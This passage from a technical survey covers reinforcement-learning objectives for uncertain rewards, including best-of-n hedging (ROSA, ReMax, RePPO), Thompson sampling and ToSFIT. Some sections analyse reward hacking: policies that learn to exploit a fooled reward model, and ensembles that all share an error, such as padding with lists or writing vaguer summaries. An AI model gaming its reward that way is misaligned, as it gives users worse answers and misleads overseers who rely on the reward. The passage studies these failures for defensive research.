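GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the six weighted reward functions mentioned earlier. The situation is a number from 0 to 10 and the action is a number from 0 to 4. Each reward function has a curve of best actions, which earn a reward of 1, and the reward falls off on either side as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The curves meet in some situations and separate in others. The ROSA policy followed all six curves, so it varied its actions where the reward functions disagreed.

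This experiment has no true reward, so it shows how the policy spreads its attempts but not whether spreading them protects against a wrong reward. The formula for unequal weights gives some idea of the protection. Suppose exactly one of the six functions is true, the weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are the probabilities, and the peaks are far apart. Eight attempts from the optimal policy then include the truly best action 79% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy that always follows the most likely function. If the same policy gets only one attempt, it finds the best action 19% of the time, while the policy that follows the most likely function still finds it 30% of the time.

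### Eight judges, some of them wrong

The noisy-judge experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is a more direct test. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on MATH problems with the panels of eight judges described earlier. Each judge rewarded only its own target answer, and six, three or one of the eight had the right target, depending on the panel.

ROSA, with either the maximum or the softmax rule, was more robust to the noise than ordinary policy gradient and two pessimistic rules: the minimum, and the average minus the standard deviation. Models trained with ROSA on the noisy MATH judges also had higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems not used in training.

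The result is surprising because the theory predicts that ordinary training should do at least as well when six judges are right. The table covers the case where each wrong judge names a different wrong answer. It shows the right answer's score under each single-reward rule, and how often the ideal ROSA policy, using the maximum, gives the right answer in one draw.

| Right judges | Average | Minimum | Average minus standard deviation | ROSA, n = 2 | ROSA, n = 8 |
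|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 | 85% | 44% |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 | 69% | 27% |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When six or three judges are right, the right answer has the highest average reward, so a policy that maximises the average is always right. More sampling cannot make the ROSA policy more accurate than that. With n = 8 and six judges right, the ROSA policy gives each of the two wrong answers a probability of 28%.

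The pessimistic rules were unlikely to do well in this test. One takes the minimum of the judges' scores. Whenever one judge is wrong, every possible answer has at least one judge against it, so the minimum is always 0 and the model gets no signal. The other rule gives a positive score only if more than half of the judges accept an answer. When three judges are right, it scores the right answer below one that no judge accepts, so it trains the model to avoid the right answer.

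Coste and colleagues' own rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, would have been a fairer comparison. With the multiple of 0.5 that they used for picking the best response, the right answer would score above zero in all three conditions (0.66, 0.26 and 0.07). ROSA's win over the pessimistic rules is therefore weak evidence against pessimism in general.

The experiment doesn't isolate why ROSA beats ordinary training, but another possible explanation is that the wrong targets are hard to learn. A model can get better at solving equations, but no general skill leads it to an arbitrary wrong number. If the model hardly ever produces the wrong targets, it is rarely rewarded for them, and the policy stays far from the 44% optimum. ROSA would then work much like best-of-n training on correct answers, which often improves pass@k. This explanation is weaker if the wrong targets are common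 mistakes.

Scoring the attempts together may also stop the model from settling on a mistake early, especially when only one judge is right. Suppose a set of eight responses has six copies of a common mistake that one judge accepts, one right answer that another judge accepts, and one answer that no judge accepts. Ordinary policy gradient reinforces the mistake six times as strongly as the right answer, while ROSA credits only the right answer.

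This advantage grows with more attempts at test time. Suppose each of eight answers is favoured by one judge. A policy that settles on one answer at random is right on one problem in eight, however many attempts it makes. A policy that chooses evenly among the eight answers on each attempt finds the right one within eight attempts on 66% of problems.

Comparing ROSA with best-of-n training on the judges' average score would show whether ROSA's gain comes from keeping the judges separate or just from scoring the attempts together.

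Keeping the judges' rewards separate should help most when the wrong judges agree with each other. Suppose three of eight judges have the right target and the other five share a wrong one. Maximising the average reward then gives the wrong answer every time. The ideal ROSA policy gives the right answer 38% of the time at n = 2 and 48% at n = 8, and eight draws from the n = 8 policy include the right answer at least once 99.5% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the right answer among the eight, and a majority vote of the judges would choose the wrong one.

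### Correcting for known errors

A developer who can estimate how often a judge errs can also check whether its rewards still favour right answers. If the judge rejects right answers with probability f and accepts wrong ones with probability g, a right answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns g. Expected reward therefore favours right answers as long as f + g is below 1. This condition bears on whether learning fails beyond some level of noise, a question that *Rate or Fate?* raises.

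The standard correction replaces the observed reward r with (r − g)/(1 − f − g), where f is the false negative rate and g is the false positive rate. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to a judge that decides from the screen whether an agent has finished its task. Unlike hedging, correction doesn't spread probability over wrong answers. But it assumes that the error rates stay as estimated, and a policy that learns to fool the judge raises g for the responses it produces.

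### When one reward model is fooled

The judges in the MATH experiment only compare answers with fixed targets, so no clever wording can fool them. A learned reward model is easier to exploit. Suppose four equally weighted reward models score two answers like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
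| Bad answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Averaging and both pessimistic rules always choose the sound answer. ROSA doesn't. If the policy gives the bad answer with probability p and gets two attempts, the best score under model 1 is 1 unless both attempts are sound, and under the other models it is 0.8 unless both are bad. The objective is

¼ · [1 − 0.2 · (1 − p)²] + ¾ · 0.8 · (1 − p²).

Raising p changes this at the rate 0.1 · (1 − p) − 1.2 · p, which is zero at p = 1/13. The optimal policy therefore gives the bad answer 7.7% of the time. For n attempts, the same calculation gives

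p = 1 / (1 + 12^(1/(n − 1))),

which is 41% at n = 8 and approaches 50% as n grows. A second sound answer soon adds almost nothing, while one bad answer is enough to collect the extra 0.2 from the fooled model. At n = 8, this raises the objective only from 0.80 to 0.85, but a user who sees a single response gets the bad answer two times in five.

How much harm this does depends on who or what makes the final choice. Only about one in 1,200 sets of eight answers has no sound answer, so a competent human reviewer would nearly always find one. If model 1 chooses, it picks a bad answer whenever the set contains one, and 99% of sets do.

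Averaging is safe here only because the scores stop at 1, and many reward models have no upper limit on their scores. If model 1 gave the bad answer a score of 4, that answer's average would be 1 and averaging would choose it every time, a kind of failure Coste and colleagues warn about. ROSA would choose it 57% of the time at n = 2 and 51% at n = 8, while the minimum would still never choose it.

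The same scores could also come from four types of user, three of whom find an answer useless while the fourth prefers it to a compromise that everyone rates at 0.8. In that case, ROSA should occasionally try that answer, and the pessimistic rules wrongly drop it. The table doesn't distinguish a fooled reward model from an unusual taste, so the developer has to know which kind of disagreement the reward functions represent.

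### Errors that all the reward models share

If all four models gave the bad answer a reward of 1, every method discussed here would choose it every time. Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error that they all make.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors even with separately pretrained reward models. On a helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

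Training may move the policy so far from the reward models' data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result about averaging. As an ensemble grows, the models' independent errors cancel, and the remaining effect of these errors shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the ensemble's size. But a bias that all the models share remains, and the policy approaches the one that the biased average would produce.

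ROSA also cannot protect against an error that all its reward functions share, since it can only hedge between possibilities that some reward function represents. A check from outside the ensemble is more likely to expose such an error. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when a language model that had not seen the preference data compared the responses than when an evaluator trained on that data did.

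### Choosing between hedging and caution

Hedging makes sense when the reward functions represent different acceptable answers, or competing guesses that a later test can decide between. Pessimism suits a system that acts on one response without checking it, particularly if a bad response could do serious harm and the reward models are easy to fool. Pessimism works poorly when some reward models are likely to give good answers low scores, because a single such model can then rule out every good answer.

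A developer can also combine the two by separating quality from taste. The answer-length experiment is similar, because all four reward functions require a correct answer and differ only in the length they accept. Where quality depends on learned reward models, the developer could take the minimum of their scores and multiply every taste reward by it. In the fooled-model example, the bad answer would then score 0 under every reward function, so ROSA would never choose it. GX-Chen and colleagues didn't test this combination, and none of their experiments trains against a learned reward model that the policy could exploit.

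## Exploration in tasks with many steps

In most of the earlier examples, someone checks several attempts and keeps the best, but a game-playing agent takes one action at a time and has to accept the result. Varying its actions can still help, because what it learns from one try improves its later choices. Nishimori and colleagues use the ReMax objective for this kind of exploration. Here the uncertainty is temporary. The distribution over reward functions narrows as data comes in, and the policy should become deterministic again.

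### One real action, several imaginary ones

In the earlier choice, the safe option gives 2, while the risky one here has a 10% chance of giving 10 every time and otherwise never gives anything. An agent that maximises its expected reward in each round compares 2 with 1, so it always picks the safe option and never finds out whether the risky one is better. Trying the risky option once lowers the expected reward in that round by 1. But there is a 10% chance that the agent can then get 8 more in every later round, an average gain of 0.8 per round, so trying it once raises the expected total reward if at least two more rounds follow.

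ReMax makes the agent try the risky option without counting rounds. The agent keeps a distribution over each action's possible value and finds the policy with the highest expected best-of-n score under that distribution. It then draws one action from the policy and uses the result to update the distribution. Because the n attempts are hypothetical, n sets how much the agent explores. For a language model, n is normally the number of responses that someone will actually check.

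In Nishimori and colleagues' simplest example, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent is 75% sure that the first is the better one. With n = 1, it always picks the first. Under the formula for unequal weights, it picks the first 75% of the time with n = 2, 63% with n = 3 and 57% with n = 5.

Suppose the payments are noisy, and after some tries the agent is 99% sure that the first action is better. It then picks that action 99% of the time with n = 2, but only 76% of the time with n = 5. Both policies become deterministic once the agent is certain, but the agent explores for longer with the larger n.

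### The size of the possible reward

The oldest method for this kind of problem is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one reward function from its distribution and takes the action that is best under that function, so it picks each action with the probability that the action is best. In the example with two actions, ReMax with n = 2 does exactly this.

The two methods differ when the size of the reward varies. Nishimori and colleagues kept the risky option's average reward at 1 and varied its possible reward, v. For v above 2, the best policy for two attempts picks the risky option with probability (v − 2)/(3v − 4). The table compares this policy with Thompson sampling and with an entropy bonus at temperature 1.

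| Possible reward | Chance of it | ReMax, n = 2 | Thompson sampling | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% | 10% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1% | 27% |

The entropy bonus depends only on average rewards, so it wastes tries on a risky option that can't beat the safe one. Thompson sampling depends on how likely an action is to be the best, while ReMax also depends on how much better it could be. When the risky option has a 1% chance of a reward of 100, ReMax tries it after about three rounds on average, and Thompson sampling after about a hundred.

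On ordinary test problems, this difference hardly mattered. Nishimori and colleagues ran ReMax with n = 2 and n = 3 on problems with ten actions and 1,000 rounds. They measured regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always picking the best action. ReMax's regret was close to that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, a standard method that picks the action with the highest plausible value. A policy that picked actions according to their estimated averages did worse. ReMax needed more computation than Thompson sampling, though, because it took 50 gradient steps in every round instead of a single draw.

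### What the regret bounds guarantee

Tong and colleagues proved that this kind of exploration works in the long run. They assume K actions whose rewards vary around fixed averages in a bell curve, and an agent that finds the exact ReMax optimum in every round. For any fixed n of at least two, the expected regret after T rounds then grows no faster than

√( (n − 1) · K · T · log T ).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The constant in front depends on the problem and gets large when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best.

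If all the averages are different, a sharper result applies. Write Δⱼ for the gap between the best action's average and that of action j. For large T, the regret is at most about

2 · (n − 1) · log T · Σ 1/Δⱼ, with the sum running over all actions except the best.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no method that works reasonably well on every problem of this kind can do better than 2 · log T · Σ 1/Δⱼ in the long run. So ReMax with n = 2 is asymptotically optimal. For larger n, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of n − 1.

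The example with two actions suggests where this factor comes from. There, the odds that the policy picks an action equal the odds that the action is the better one, raised to the power 1/(n − 1). With n = 4, if the odds are a million to one that an action is better, the policy picks it only a hundred times as often as the other. An agent with n = 4 therefore needs about three times as many observations as one with n = 2 to become equally decisive. Each round still uses only one action, so the additional exploration reduces reward.

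One advantage of a larger n is that it can reduce the regret from underestimating the best action. If that action gives unlucky results at first, the agent underestimates it and rarely picks it, so the mistake can last a long time. Tong and colleagues tested this on a problem with 16 actions, whose average rewards ran from 1.5 down to 0 in steps of 0.1. Over the first 20,000 rounds, regret from rounds in which the agent underestimated the best action fell steadily as n rose from 2 to 4, but total regret was lowest at n = 3. When they continued the runs to 100 million rounds, regret was growing faster with n = 3 than with n = 2, and faster still with n = 4.

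Recovery from bad luck can be very slow. In another test with n = 2, the best action's first result was replaced with an unusually bad one. The agent took tens of rounds on average to return to the best action when that result came from the worst 1% of possible results, and millions when it came from the worst ten-millionth. Such bad luck is rare enough that the average wait still seems to be finite.

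Two equally good wrong actions make recovery slower. While the agent is unsure which of them is better, each seems likely to improve on the other, so the agent keeps giving them probability that could go to the neglected best action. This is why the sharper bound requires all the averages to differ.

### Replacing repeated tries with a value estimate

In a game, an action's worth depends on everything that follows. To compare several actions from the same position, an agent would have to return to that position and play on to the end for each one. Koyamada and colleagues did this in a 2022 preprint, using a simulator that could restore earlier positions, but most environments can't restore them, and the method takes a lot of computation even where it works.

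The 2026 version uses a value estimate, Q(s, a), which is a neural network's prediction of the total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. Each of the n imaginary attempts is then one lookup in the list of predictions.

If the list of actions is short, the program doesn't even have to sample. Sort the predicted values from highest to lowest, q₁ to q_K, and let Cⱼ be the total probability that the policy gives to the top j actions. All n attempts miss the top j actions with probability (1 − Cⱼ)ⁿ, so the expected best value is

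q₁ − Σ (qⱼ − qⱼ₊₁) · (1 − Cⱼ)ⁿ, with the sum running from j = 1 to K − 1.

The time this takes doesn't depend on n, but it does require a list of all the actions.

### The gradient as an expected improvement

The gradient starts from the same credit as in ROSA, which compares each attempt with other real attempts. A game-playing agent observes the outcome of only one action, so Nishimori and colleagues average over the other attempts instead, using the policy's probabilities and the value estimates. If W is the best value among n − 1 attempts drawn from the policy, the expected improvement of action a is

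EI(a) = E [ max(Q(s, a) − W, 0) ].

All n attempts play the same role, so the gradient is

n · E [ EI(a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ], with a single action a drawn from the policy.

The agent can now play one action, observe the total reward R that follows, and put R in place of Q(s, a). With vⱼ = max(R − qⱼ, 0), the same sorting argument gives

EI = v₁ + Σ (vⱼ₊₁ − vⱼ) · (1 − Cⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Substituting R makes the method favour actions with noisy outcomes as well as actions of uncertain value, though only the uncertain ones are worth exploring. Suppose the other attempts are worth 2, and an action leads to 4 or 0 with equal chances. Its average is also 2, so it is no improvement. But it earns a credit of 2 when the outcome is 4 and no credit when the outcome is 0, so its average credit is 1.

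Nothing in the formula requires n to be a whole number, so n = 1.5 gives a policy gradient between those for one and two attempts. For example, suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the policy currently picks them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. The table shows each action's expected improvement minus the policy's average:

| n | Worth 3 | Worth 2 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 | −1.60 |
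| 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.15 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.25 |

Ordinary training, with n = 1, makes the second action more likely because it is better than the policy's average, even though it isn't the best. With n = 2, training barely changes the action's probability, and with n = 3 it lowers it. A larger n therefore makes the agent less likely to settle on a common, fairly good action, while values below 1 make it commit sooner.

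### Results in games

Nishimori and colleagues built this gradient into PPO, the policy-gradient method from which GRPO descends, and called the result RePPO. They had to correct for errors in the value estimate. If the real outcome R is higher than the network's prediction for the same action, the action appears to improve on itself and gets too much credit. RePPO therefore replaces that prediction with R before computing the improvement. Without this correction, scores fell substantially.

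The first test of RePPO used MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, with ten runs per method. RePPO had no exploration bonus but did better overall than PPO with either an entropy bonus or a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its median score was about the same as that of PQN, a strong method of a different type, and its mean score was higher. RePPO scored best with n between 1.2 and 1.4, and worse on either side of that range. Because RePPO and the PPO baselines used different settings to estimate returns, the comparison between values of n is better evidence that the objective helps than the comparison with PPO.

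Craftax is a much larger game in which the agent has to survive, gather materials and plan far ahead. After a billion steps, the methods had reached these shares of the maximum reward, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Without entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31% | 11.66% |
| PPO with action values | 9.31% | 11.85% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 9.62% | 11.68% |
| RePPO, n = 1.2 | 11.87% | |
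| RePPO, n = 1.4 | 10.79% | |

RePPO at n = 1.2 matches the methods with an entropy bonus but doesn't beat them. It replaces one setting that needs tuning with another, and raising n from 1.2 to 1.4 loses nearly half of the gain over plain PPO. All the methods are far from mastering the game.

On ten full Atari games reputed to be hard to explore, RePPO did best with n between 0.9 and 1.0, meaning no additional exploration. PPO also did better on these games without its entropy bonus. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that the games may need less exploration than people thought. But they may instead need more systematic exploration than random variation from one step to the next.

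None of these experiments used an explicit distribution over reward functions. RePPO has a single value network, and Nishimori and colleagues treat its changes during training as if they were draws from a distribution. Each update uses only one estimate, and the best policy under a single estimate is deterministic for every n. The variety could therefore come entirely from how n > 1 changes the gradient during training, as it does with a known reward. The experiments are good evidence that the gradient is useful, but weak evidence that this is because of uncertainty about the reward. A stronger test would be to train several value networks and average the objective over them, which Nishimori and colleagues suggest as future work.

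### Continuous actions

A robot's action is usually a set of continuous numbers, such as the force on each joint, so the program can't list and sort all the options. In *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, Nishimori and Parmas (2026) draw a batch of 8 or 16 actions from the policy and use all subsets of n actions in the batch to estimate the expected value of the best of n. The value network is differentiable, so they can also compute how a small change to each action would affect its value, and use this to train the policy.

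Their policy draws actions from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which they call its scale. They show why a best-of-n objective widens this curve, even when the reward is known. Suppose an action a has the reward −a², so that the best action is 0. With one attempt, the expected reward is −μ² − σ², and a wider curve always lowers it. The expected best of two attempts is the average of the two plus half the expected gap between them. At μ = 1, it is roughly

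−1 − σ² + 1.13σ.

For small σ, the last term outweighs the second, so the gradient widens the curve until σ is just under 0.6. The best policy is still to pick 0 every time. At μ = 0, the expected best is −0.36σ², so the gradient narrows the curve again, about a third as fast as ordinary training does.

Nishimori and Parmas prove that the curve widens whenever there is more than one attempt and the reward is sufficiently smooth, as long as the curve is narrow and its mean isn't at a flat point of the reward.

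Adam largely removes the slower narrowing because it rescales each step. In three robot tasks, the gradients with n = 4 were 44% to 81% as large as with n = 1, but the steps were about the same size. RePPO also uses Adam, so a general slowdown may not explain its results either. This rescaling would not remove the shift of credit from fairly good actions to the best one.

On seven simulated robot tasks, the ReMAC algorithm with n > 1 achieved returns comparable to those of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method with an entropy bonus. ReMAC's actions were more random with n > 1 than with n = 1 in six of the seven tasks. Training took 93 minutes with batches of eight actions, compared with 63 minutes for SAC.

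More random actions did not reliably take the robots to more varied situations. Nishimori and Parmas measured this in three tasks and found no consistent gain over SAC or from a larger n. They also tested a reaching task in which the robot arm earns a reward only while it is very close to the target. SAC scored 29.2 out of a possible 50 points, and ReMAC scored between 27.9 and 32.4, depending on n. SAC can do this task with random variation alone, so these scores don't show whether ReMAC can carry out the long, purposeful detours that harder tasks require.

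### Thompson sampling with language models

Thompson sampling requires finding the best action under the reward function the agent has drawn. This is easy with ten actions, but a language model has too many possible responses to search through them all. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) avoid the search with a method called ToSFIT, which trains the model to give each response with the probability that it is the best one. Sampling from the model then amounts to Thompson sampling.

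ToSFIT models the uncertainty explicitly. A statistical model called a Gaussian process looks at the responses scored so far and predicts, for any response y, an expected reward μ(y) and a standard deviation σ(y). The language model then trains on the objective

Σ π(y) · [ μ(y) + σ(y) · √(−2 · ln π(y)) ].

The second term is a bonus for uncertain responses that the model rarely gives. It is 3.0 standard deviations for a response with a probability of 1% and 1.2 for one with a probability of 50%. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it disappears as the predictions become certain, leaving only the expected reward, which a deterministic policy can maximize. The policy that maximizes the full objective only approximates Thompson sampling's probabilities.

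In each round, the program samples a response, has it scored, updates the Gaussian process and takes one or more gradient steps. The regret bound has two parts. The first depends on how much information the scores can provide about the reward function, and it can stay small even when the number of possible responses is extremely large. The second measures how far the language model lags behind the objective's current optimum, and this lag starts smaller if the model already gives sensible responses.

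Menet and colleagues tested ToSFIT on answering customers' questions, designing heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. Across 25 runs per task, and with the same number of scored responses, it found better solutions than seven alternatives, including reinforcement learning with and without an entropy bonus. Leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made the circuits much worse, as the second part of the bound would suggest. A high learning rate helped at first, but the model then lost its prior knowledge and stopped improving. Menet and colleagues didn't compare ToSFIT with a best-of-n objective, so it is unclear which would explore better.

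The method also suits laboratories that can test several candidates at once, because independent draws from an uncertain model already differ. With 16 proteins per round, ToSFIT needed somewhat more tests in total but far fewer rounds.

Thompson sampling can also choose what a model trains on. To avoid problems that give GRPO no learning signal, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) sorts problems into groups by difficulty and keeps an uncertain estimate of how mixed the results in each group will be. The program draws a value for each group and trains on the group with the highest draw. On mathematics problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% when the program chose problems at random. Because the model keeps changing, the program increases its uncertainty about any group it hasn't used for a while, and so eventually tries that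 group again.

Collecting human judgements is the expensive step in training from human preferences. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) uses a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty to choose which two responses a rater should compare. A 9-billion-parameter language model trained this way on fewer than 20,000 comparisons did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000. The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human raters. Unlike the conventional method, this one also updates the reward model and the language model continuously as comparisons arrive, so only part of the tenfold reduction in comparisons comes from using uncertainty to guide exploration.
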